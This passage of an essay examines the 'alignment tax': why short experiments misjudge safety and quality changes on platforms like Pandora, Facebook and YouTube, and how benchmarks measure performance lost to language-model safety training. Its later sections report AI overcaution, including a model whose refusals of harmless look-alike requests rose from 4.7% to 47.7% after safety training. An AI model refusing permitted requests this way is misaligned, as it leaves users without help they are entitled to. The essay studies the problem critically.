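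Some effects involve no lasting learning. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports on a test in which Spotify gave people personalised podcast recommendations. The large effects seen during the test shrank quickly once it ended, and in some cases disappeared. People didn't go on to seek out more podcasts by themselves. This suggests that the effect depended on seeing the recommendations, but it doesn't show that the effect would have faded if Spotify had kept them. For a change like that, a short test may give a fair idea of what happens if the change is permanent.

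### What a two-week test would find

The same kind of curve can turn a loss into a gain. In this invented example, a feed starts to demote clickbait. Daily users fall by 0.5% at first, but the effect eventually settles at a gain of 0.3%, and half of the remaining gap closes every 30 days:

*effect on day t, in % = 0.3 − 0.8 × 2^(−t/30)*

| Day | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
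|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50% | −0.50% |
| 14 | −0.28% | −0.38% |
| 30 | −0.10% | −0.28% |
| 42 | about 0 | −0.21% |
| 90 | +0.20% | −0.04% |
| 180 | +0.29% | +0.11% |

A company that stopped the experiment on day 14 would find a loss of 0.28% on the last day, or 0.38% if it averaged the whole two weeks, and might well drop the change. The daily effect crosses zero near day 42, but the average since the start doesn't cross zero until about day 105 because it includes the early losses. A company with a long experiment should therefore look at the most recent weeks separately.

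A half-life of 30 days is realistic for this outcome. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. That effect grows from near zero, which is a milder problem than the one in the table. If it follows the same exponential curve, a measurement on day 14 would have the right sign but only about 28% of the final size.

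### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

Some effects take much longer than that. The best public evidence comes from the music service Pandora, which varied how many ads people heard from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million listeners.

Pandora randomly assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine groups, which got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% were a control group with the usual four breaks of 1.5 ads. Pandora also randomly assigned people who joined during the experiment. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, and the changes applied only to the mobile app, so listeners actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

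In the final month, the group with the fewest ads listened 1.8% more hours than the control group, and the group with the most ads listened 2.9% fewer. Across all groups, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. These differences grew for a year and mostly settled only after 12 to 15 months.

Early in Pandora's experiment, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three. Sigerson and colleagues say, more cautiously, that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Pandora phased in the new ad loads over six weeks, which would make early effects smaller, but this can't explain most of the growth because the estimates adjust for the number of ads people actually heard and kept rising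 long after the six weeks.

Different outcomes also settle at different speeds. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that listening took more than a year to stabilise but subscriptions took less than six months. The first experiment had found that more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free version. So if Pandora had judged a higher ad load at six months, it would have counted nearly all of the new subscriptions but only part of the lost listening, and would have overestimated the benefit of the extra ads.

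Gains can also be slow to appear. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a nine-week Spotify test of recommendations chosen for how much people would listen to a podcast over time. In week eight, people who got them spent 1.7% more minutes on podcasts, and 5.4% more people had found a podcast they kept listening to. Successful recommendations from the start of the test took many weeks to have their full effect, presumably because someone has to try a show, like it and come back for later episodes.

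### Trust

Goli and colleagues attribute about 82% of Pandora's lost listening to people using the app on fewer days or not using it at all in the final month. With one extra ad per hour, people used Pandora on about 1% fewer days and were about 0.9% less likely to use it at all in the final month. On the days when they did use it, they listened for 0.4% less time.

Loss of trust could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone opens a news app five times a day because the headlines usually lead to good stories. If half the headlines start to disappoint, they may click as often as before for a while, or even more often as they look for a good story. A month later, they may open the app only three times a day. A clickbait filter would reduce clicks at once, but visits would rise only after people noticed that the headlines had improved.

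Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed people very poor results during an experiment, yet the number of different searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better next to bad results. The researchers predicted that customers would move to competitors over time, and a later experiment in which Bing made its results worse on purpose found that people came back less often. They recommend judging changes to search mainly by how often each user comes back, since satisfied people return more. This is a better measure than the number of searches, but it can also take time to change, as it did at Pandora.

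### Who stays and who gets counted

The average behavior of a platform's users can change even if no individual changes, because some kinds of people stay longer than others. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, has a simple model of this. The same number of new people join in every period, and each current user may leave:

*chance of leaving = (1 − q) × (1 − e)*

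Here q is the quality of that person's recommendations, from 0 to 1, and e is everything else that makes them likely to stay. The number of users stops changing when as many people leave as join. For example, if 100 people join and 10% of users leave each month, the platform ends up with 1,000 users.

In Ma's simulation, half of new users get good recommendations (q = 0.75) and half get poor ones (q = 0.25). The people with good recommendations stay longer, so they make up three quarters of all users at any time. The company then brings in a new ranking that raises the poor recommendations to 0.44 and lowers the good ones only slightly, to 0.70. Ma's equations give these results:

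| | Old ranking | New ranking, first period | New ranking, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of recommendations | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (old ranking = 100) | 100 | 100.4 | 96.5 |

A one-period test would show better recommendations and fewer people leaving. But the number of users, after rising for two periods, falls below its old level in the seventh and ends up 3.5% lower.

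A small drop in quality matters a lot for people who would otherwise have stayed a long time. When quality (q) falls from 0.75 to 0.70, their chance of leaving rises by 19%. Few of them leave in any one period, so the damage builds up slowly. People with poor recommendations come and go quickly, so almost all of their improvement arrives early.

A short test can also make a good change look harmful, and this error matters more for safety. Suppose that a clickbait filter raises quality from 0.75 to 0.78 for the long-staying group but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.10 for the other group. In Ma's model, 4% more people than before would leave in the first period, but the platform would eventually have 6% more users.

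This model is theoretical, uses no data from a real platform, and predicts these errors only for rather lopsided changes. For the first kind of error, Ma finds that the percentage gain for one group must be more than nine times the percentage loss for the other. The model also applies to mature platforms that people can freely join and leave. Real platforms change their rankings all the time, so they may never reach the long-run state. An experiment that adds new users to the treatment and control groups at random, as Pandora's did, would detect this kind of drift if it ran for long enough.

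Short tests also over-represent heavy users, which can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 people visit a site every day and another 1,000 visit once a month. A one-week test will include all the daily visitors but only about 230 of the monthly ones. If a clickbait filter lowers the daily visitors' average rating of the feed by 1 point and raises the monthly visitors' rating by 2 points, the average effect across all 2,000 people is a gain of 0.5 points, but the test would show a loss of about 0.4.

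A longer test would include more of the monthly visitors. If the company knows how often each person usually visits, it could also give extra weight to the few monthly visitors already in the test. Neither method captures the effect on people who don't visit during the test, and winning them back may be one of the main benefits of a better feed.

### How often effects change sign

People who run experiments for a living mostly don't worry about reversals, which is the strongest argument for trusting short tests, at least about the direction of an effect. Participants in the workshop behind the August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues thought reversals were rare and overstated in the public literature, because a reversal is more interesting to write about than a result that stays the same.

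The organisers drafted a list of propositions beforehand, based on public evidence and their own experience. The 26 experts spent eight hours discussing and revising them, then worked with the organisers to check that the final version reflected what the industry knows. The paper therefore draws on the judgment of people who have seen many unpublished experiments. However, much of the evidence is their recollection, which outsiders can't check.

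Some public evidence suggests that running an experiment for longer rarely reverses its result. Microsoft's researchers couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and in 200 tests at Netflix, results at two weeks and two months led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. Microsoft's finding is a little weaker than it sounds, because a statistically insignificant loss of 0.28% could have become a real gain without counting as a reversal, and nobody could have noticed a reversal that happened after a test ended.

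More recently, *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reported daily results from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, up to day 55. The company's metrics varied a good deal, but they tended to rise and fall together in the treatment and control groups, so the difference between the groups was generally much steadier than the metrics. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate from a short test.

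But an effect can be steady by this standard and still change sign. If orders go up and down by 10% from week to week, an effect that moves from −0.5% to +0.3% will look almost flat by comparison. Fifty-five days is also shorter than the year or more that listening took to settle at Pandora.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies tend to save them for their most significant changes, which may not behave like ordinary ones. The workshop's view that reversals are rare is probably right for the typical product change, but we can't infer from it how rare they are for a particular type of change.

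The participants did name three cases in which reversals are more common. One is aggressive monetisation in games, where pushing players to spend raises revenue at first but later drives them away. Another is pricing, where Airbnb found that the effect of a price change can switch sign because of what it calls lead-day bias. People book a given night anywhere from months ahead to the last minute, so a short test of a new pricing rule may miss many of the bookings it affects.

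The remaining case is changes to content quality or relevance signals, which include clickbait filters and many other safety interventions on feeds. A clickbait filter reduces clicks immediately and increases visits gradually, so its total effect changes from negative to positive if the delayed gain is larger than the initial loss.

Most product changes don't have this structure. If a page loads faster or a search engine finds better results, people benefit at once and have more reason to come back. A short test of such a change may get the size of the effect wrong but will usually get the direction right. This could explain why experts see few reversals overall and still single out content quality. Long tests at Facebook and YouTube that changed how much low-quality content people saw found reversals, but a handful of published cases is too few to tell how often such changes reverse. Sigerson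 and colleagues think that changes to chatbots may pose a similar problem, though all their public examples of how effects develop come from other products.

Reversals from loss to gain are probably more common than the records suggest. Companies usually end a test early if the results are clearly bad, so they have more long-run data on changes that started well. If a clickbait filter lost users for six weeks and gained them afterwards, the company would often remove it before the gain appeared and record it as a failure.

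## Platform safety and quality changes measured over months and years

Some platforms have kept a quality filter or similar change running even though it reduced activity at first, and a few of the results are public. In several cases, the early loss later became a gain. In others, such as tests of chronological feeds, the loss lasted throughout the measurement period.

### Early losses that became gains

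In Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", mentioned earlier, users without some quality filters were more active after one month but less active after two years. (Integrity is the industry's word for work against spam, abuse and misinformation.) Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figure, a 0.4% rise in impressions, from a leaked Facebook document and the two-year result from Horwitz's 2023 book about the company. They don't say how large the two-year loss was, so it could be more or less than 0.4%.

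In *Broken Code*, an interview by Hendrix (2023) that shares its title with the book, Horwitz said he had more than 20,000 pages of unredacted company documents and could contact the people who did the work. But outsiders can't check the analysis, and the late result probably reflects more than the filters that were missing at the start, because over two years a company adds new filters and changes its ranking in other ways, and some of these changes work against each other. Horwitz said that until late 2019 Facebook had no working automatic check on whether a change made for growth also increased hate speech. Once it had one, the company realised that six months of growth changes had been undoing its integrity work on ranking.

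Meta, Facebook's parent company, also describes a different kind of holdout, in which it delays enforcement against a small share of the posts that break its rules. This helps Meta measure the effects of enforcement. The holdout can't show whether people who see fewer of these posts return more often, because it selects posts rather than people.

YouTube saw a pattern similar to Facebook's, but over a much shorter period. The company lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and compared viewers with a holdout group. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations for more than a decade, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

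In its 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube says that demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and doesn't mention an early fall. Both versions could be right. If the 0.5% gain is an average that includes three weeks at −0.5%, watch time must have been about 0.9% higher in the remaining weeks. The 0.5% could instead be the gain at the end of the period. Or one version may be slightly garbled, since both contain the same number with opposite signs. Watch time ended up higher in both versions, but both come from the company.

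Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Compared with a control group, they spent less time on Facebook at first but more after a year. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team for this result but give no figures. A plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to notifications once most are worth opening. Fewer prompts don't always increase use, though. At Pinterest, adding badges to the app's icon still raised daily users by 2.5% in the long run.

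Microsoft tested the opposite change by deliberately making Bing's search results worse. At first, people refined their searches more to complete the same task. They came back less often only as they lost confidence in Bing. This example is better sourced than the others, because Microsoft's researchers described the experiment in a 2013 paper. But it concerns the basic usefulness of a search engine, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when a company removes harmful material that people want to see.

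The last and weakest of the five cases is YouTube's decision in 2012 to rank videos partly by how long people watched them, after relying on clicks. YouTube gives the example of someone who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it. A system that counts clicks scores each of those videos as a success. Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change. Cunningham and colleagues write that retention rose in the long run and cite a 2021 piece by Goodrow, but YouTube's account from that year gives only the fall in views. Neither source describes a comparison group, and YouTube could have gained users after 2012 for many other reasons.

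### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, rather than the ones the platform expects people to click on or reply to. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed that was mostly chronological. After ten days they spent 3% less time on Facebook, and the time they spent was still falling when the experiment ended. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram ran longer experiments with outside researchers. Over three months, people with mostly chronological feeds spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

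The longest public comparison is from Twitter, now X, which began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016. A 2022 paper reported that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. At the workshop that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, several other companies said they had run such comparisons for months or years, and that time spent and retention stayed substantially lower on the chronological feed. The 2018 result comes from a leaked document, but researchers published the 2020 and Twitter results, so the evidence here is better than it is for most of the reversals.

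People's lower use of chronological feeds is poor evidence about the cost of safety, because a chronological feed can be less safe. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the share of "marginally abusive" posts among those people saw was about 8% higher with the chronological feed. The normal feeds combined predictions of engagement with quality filters, and people who moved to a chronological feed lost the predictions and at least part of the filtering. Their lower use mostly shows how much engagement ranking is worth to a platform, and a clickbait filter leaves that ranking in place.

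The experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed, which *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates with a model. When the whole simulated platform switches, people's attention spreads over more varied content and the network becomes less segregated in every month, with a modest loss of engagement. Experiments on individuals found no change in political attitudes, but they weren't designed to detect effects like these. These results suggest that such experiments could miss a benefit. The modest loss in the simulation isn't a good reason to expect a small cost, because real users cut their time by 10 to 20%.

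The same paper finds a combination of changes that improves engagement, variety and segregation together, but the improvements in variety and segregation are only about a tenth of those from the chronological feed. In this model, a platform can therefore improve all three at once, but it could improve variety and segregation much more by giving up some engagement.

### Hiding toxic posts

Outside researchers can test a safety change without a platform's permission by asking people to install a browser extension that alters what they see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues did this with 742 people in 2022 (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them, chosen at random. It hid anything that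 at least 30% of people were predicted to call toxic, about 7% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown.

People in the treated group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and 6.8% less on YouTube than they otherwise would have. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly, though people opened it less often. Facebook showed them 27% fewer ads. If ads fell by that much across a whole platform, advertisers would have to pay about 37% more per ad for revenue to stay level.

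Most of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors. The estimates for the three platforms add up to about 2.3 fewer minutes a day, while time on 38 other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes. So if only one platform hides toxic posts, some of its users may just read such posts elsewhere. The platform would then lose user time, and its users would benefit less than it would estimate from its own data.

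The intervention also benefited other people, because treated users wrote posts and comments that were about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less on Twitter. An A/B test that measures only clicks and time spent would miss this benefit.

The experiment was well designed, and the researchers preregistered their main analysis, but it lasted only six weeks. YouTube's watch time was still down at three weeks and took up to three months to recover, so a similar recovery could easily have come after this experiment ended. That recovery would have to be far larger, since Facebook would need to make up 9%, compared with 0.5% for YouTube. Participants were also heavy desktop users, mostly recruited through Twitter ads, and the extension did not work on their phones.

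### Re-ranking for social benefit

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a longer experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people in the United States. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value and the other with posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

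Across all five, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The Facebook loss would be about 2.6% if these people used it as much as those in the toxicity experiment. If a platform already ranks its feed to maximise time spent, almost any other ranking should reduce it, so the result for X suggests that its feed wasn't maximising time very well. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment that switched X users between its algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement. Perhaps a safety change reduces time spent less on a platform whose ranking was worse at maximising it.

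The benefit was small. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This could be luck, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. But the effect is probably real, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and two earlier experiments found reductions of 2.1 and about 1 point.

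People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

Stray and colleagues think they measured the settled effects, because people usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That may be optimistic, because listening on Pandora took more than a year to settle. They also report averages over the experiment, so readers can't tell whether the loss on Facebook was shrinking or growing by the end.

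Another limitation of browser extensions is that the platform's own software doesn't account for them. In the toxicity experiment, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube kept offering treated users just as much toxic material as before. When a platform makes a change itself, its recommender learns from how people respond, which can completely change the result.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. To encourage users to go to bed, the platform recorded short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late. For about a week in 2022, it gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user after one such video had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

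Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. The two groups had been almost identical the week before. The increase continued for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that their watching the reminders led it to show them more.

These effects are surprisingly large for one short video that fewer than a fifth of treated users received, so another experiment should confirm the exact figures. Still, a company that measured the campaign's alignment tax as lost use would have found a negative tax, even though the extra use was the harm the campaign was meant to reduce.

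### Does safety pay for itself?

The evidence from Facebook and YouTube that safety changes eventually make up for their initial losses is weaker than it looks. Only YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos comes with a figure for the later gain, and that figure is from a post in which the company argues that "Responsibility is good for business," a claim it had reasons to want people to believe.

Reversals are also more likely to be published than lasting losses, as participants in the workshop behind the paper by Sigerson and colleagues pointed out. Suppose companies run 100 long tests of quality changes, and the early loss becomes a gain in 20 of them and persists in the other 80. If 10 of the reversals and 4 of the lasting losses become public, outsiders will think that reversals happen about 70% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

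A more basic problem is that "quality" covers very different things. Cunningham and colleagues use the word for scores that measure spam, nudity, toxicity, unoriginal posts and how informative something is. The filters that mattered most in Facebook's holdout targeted clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to show ads). Both disappoint people who click on them, so removing them can plausibly build trust in the feed.

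That explanation doesn't work for harmful material that people enjoy. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Removing the video would not make that person trust the feed more, and might make them leave. Removing misinformation would mainly benefit other people, who might otherwise face the consequences of false beliefs about, say, vaccines.

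YouTube says that borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, aren't especially engaging. As evidence, it says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But a video's views depend on how often YouTube recommends it, and YouTube demotes borderline videos. Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the link between quality and engagement from what a ranked feed already shows. Many participants in their workshop had found that lower-quality posts got more engagement, and some thought the relationship was strongest for politics and health.

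YouTube has a better argument about money. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so the company can lose revenue when people watch them. A safety change could therefore be profitable even if watch time never recovered. But it is hard to know how strongly advertisers would react. Many complained about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and the average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 to $0.68 the next year, but by 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers may not respond much to toxicity.

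Even a clear gain in retention wouldn't show that users were better off. After 2012 YouTube built its business around watch time, which was a better measure than clicks but still counted hours that people regretted the same as any others. By 2019 it was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" to answer criticism that the site was addictive and socially corrosive (Fortune, 2019). It now also asks people to rate videos, and counts time as valuable only if they give four or five stars.

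Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues examined this gap between use and benefit in a survey of 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for it. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted to be paid more to read further hateful posts, though not significantly more to read posts that only contained swearing. So people may engage more with hateful posts while being worse off for seeing them. If so, people in the extension experiment were better off without some of the 9% of Facebook time they lost.

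People with access to the unpublished experiments mostly agree that quality benefits platforms, which is a good argument for that view. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with 18 participants, in which seven major platforms took part. The participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score significantly increase long-term retention when used in ranking. Most platforms also give these scores a lot of weight, even though doing so reduces engagement at first. They may do this partly to satisfy regulators, advertisers or app stores, but it would be odd for so many competitors to accept a large permanent loss of users.

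The later workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe also supports this, since its participants singled out content quality despite their general doubts about reversals. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because the two papers share four authors and the second relies on the first for its account of the Facebook and YouTube cases.

The pattern is probably real for clickbait, spam and irrelevant notifications. Several companies have found it, and it makes sense because these things waste the time of the people who click on them. There is no comparable evidence of a late gain from removing hateful or polarising posts, and the best experiments so far mostly found lower use of Facebook. A team that wants to remove such posts should be prepared to argue that the benefit to users and others justifies a lasting drop in use.

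### Stopping after two weeks

Most of these sources don't give a result for day 14, so the table uses the nearest early result. It also assumes that the team would have judged the change by the measure that moved first.

| Change | What the team would have concluded after two weeks | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes filters against clickbait and ad farms | The filters cost activity, so remove them for everyone | Users without the filters were less active after two years |
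| YouTube demotes tabloid videos | The change loses watch time, so drop it | Watch time was higher within three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | People spend less time on Facebook, so go back to sending more | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing makes its results worse | People search more, so the worse results seem more engaging | People came back less often |
| YouTube ranks partly by watch time | Views are down 20%, so go back to clicks alone | Retention reportedly rose |
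| Facebook makes the feed mostly chronological | Time spent is a few percent lower, so keep the normal ranking | Time spent was 20% lower over three months in a later test |
| Researchers hide toxic posts | Hiding them reduces use, so it is bad for business | Use was lower over six weeks; nobody has measured it for longer |
| A video platform shows sleep reminders | The reminders backfired, but the problem ends with the campaign | Use stayed higher for weeks afterwards |

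A longer test would not always have been enough. If YouTube had kept judging its 2012 ranking change by views, it might have rejected the change even after a year, because the new ranking relied less on clicks. The team at the Chinese platform could have seen the problem within the first week by measuring whether people went to bed, but a team whose goal was total use would have considered the campaign a success.

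## Alignment tax estimates from language-model benchmarks

The evidence on feeds and video sites came from watching people use them. Most published estimates of the alignment tax for language models involve no users at all. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The tax is the drop in score after safety training, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* writes as:

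*tax = Φ(model before safety training, D) − Φ(model after safety training, D)*

Here D is the set of test questions and Φ is the model's score on them. In one experiment, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer safer answers to less safe ones. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, rose from 45 to 96. Its scores on all six general tests fell:

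| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Choosing helpful and honest answers (HHH) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Language tasks with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
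| Average | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

Ordinary safety training lowered benchmark scores by 5.1 points on average, and the paper's own method, gradient projection, reduced this performance tax to 1.9. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. The method estimates which directions of change affect performance on a small sample of general tasks, then removes the part of each safety step that points in those directions. It almost eliminated the loss on following instructions, but the loss on general knowledge grew from 1.4 points to 2.9. It also raised the development tax by lengthening training, from 109 minutes to 176 in a comparison for the imitation stage alone.

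Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so the 5.1-point loss comes from the additional safety training and doesn't include any loss from the earlier training.

### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an alignment tax on OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's own, then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as a reward for further training. The resulting model scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests. Mixing in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from recovered much of the loss without making people like the answers less, but scores on translation and two reading tests stayed below GPT-3's.

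Researchers still mix in general examples to recover lost performance, and this can weaken the safety training. In the Qwen experiment, adding 10,000 general examples raised the instruction-following score only from 51.9 to 56.9, while the StrongReject score fell from 96 to 73.

InstructGPT is also a poor test of how much training a model to refuse hurts its performance, because its training didn't aim at harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for which they trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic to be both helpful and harmless. After this training, small models did worse on many different tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they saw only the question, and about as well as before when they also saw a few worked examples. This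 suggests that the training mostly helped the models understand what a question required, which worked examples can also do.

Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance" in large models. But they compared a raw model, which only continues text, with an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless, so gains from helpfulness training could hide losses from harmlessness training. A developer could isolate the effect of harmlessness training on these tests by comparing the assistant with one trained only to be helpful.

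Much larger taxes appeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short fixed thought and a refusal. Its average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its parent model had scored before being trained to reason.

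With 1,000 examples that contained long chains of reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but safety also improved less. The model still gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful questions, compared with 0.8% after training on the short refusals and 60% before any safety training. For another model, LIMO-32B, training on the long examples lowered its score on a science test by 8 points with no safety benefit, as the rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

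Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, traced much of the accuracy loss from safety training to the source of the examples. Safety examples often come from a different model, so a model trained on them also picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning. The researchers had a smaller reasoning model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short refusals cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three quarters of the loss. Its average safety score was 96.3% with the rewritten examples and 99.5% with the originals. With another set of examples, rewriting avoided only a fifth of the loss, so mismatched style can't be the whole explanation.

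By November 2026 the tax on tests like these had almost disappeared in some models. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for recognising harmful intent as they reasoned, trained them on maths and coding problems at the same time, and used a form of gradient projection. Average scores on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a model with 7 billion parameters, but rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion and from 45.9 to 47.4 for one with 1.5 billion. Safety training therefore doesn't always lower small models' scores, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) was too pessimistic in defining the safety tax as a loss that such training "will inevitably" cause.

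### What the test questions leave out

Those five tests missed a large rise in wrongful refusals. Sun and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99 to 96.

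The two results are compatible because a maths problem gives a model no reason to refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, argue that ordinary benchmark tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a lower score on them reflects side effects of training, such as forgotten knowledge. They therefore used three over-refusal tests, which consist of harmless requests that look sensitive. For each of four large models, they made a second version without its tendency to refuse, and asked another AI model which version gave the more helpful answer:

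*safety cost = how often the judge prefers the version without safety training*

If the judge must pick a winner, two equally helpful versions would each win half the time, so an alignment tax of 50% would mean no loss of helpfulness. The differences between languages are easier to interpret than the absolute figures. The tax was mostly higher for the five other languages tested than for English. On two of the three tests, differences in refusal rates were much too small to explain this. The safety-trained version could also lose when both versions answered, because its answer was less complete or less practical, which a count of refusals would miss.

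A low alignment tax can also mean that safety training hardly worked, as happened with the model Qwen3 in several languages.

Over-refusal tests have the opposite weakness to general benchmarks, because they contain almost nothing but sensitive-looking requests. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the requests to a chatbot look sensitive but are harmless, and the model wrongly refuses 10% of those. It answers everything else as well as before. The overall loss is:

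*sum over all kinds of request of (share of requests × loss on that kind) = 2% × 10% + 98% × 0% = 0.2%*

The same model would get very different results depending on who is asking:

| Source of the requests | Share that look sensitive | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 0% | 0% |
| Over-refusal test | 100% | 10% |
| All users of the chatbot | 2% | 0.2% |
| A toxicologist | 50% | 5% |

Neither kind of test provides the 0.2% figure, and the average user's loss is a poor guide to the toxicologist's. The company needs its own traffic data to set the weights, but even that data can understate the share of sensitive-looking requests, because people who have learned that a chatbot refuses certain questions may stop asking them. Click logs similarly understate interest in stories that nobody saw.

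If the 2% share also applied to the model that Sun and colleagues trained, the rise in false refusals from 4.7% to 47.7% would affect about 0.9% of all requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because writers of over-refusal tests choose requests likely to confuse a model.

Small losses on ordinary requests can matter as much as refusals. If answers to the other 98% of requests in the example became 0.5% worse, that would add 0.49% to the loss, more than twice the loss from the refusals. But a benchmark can easily miss a change that small. On a test with 500 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is 1.3 points. Using the same questions before and after training reduces the error in the difference, but often not by enough to detect such a change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks,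 of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well.

### Averages that nobody chose

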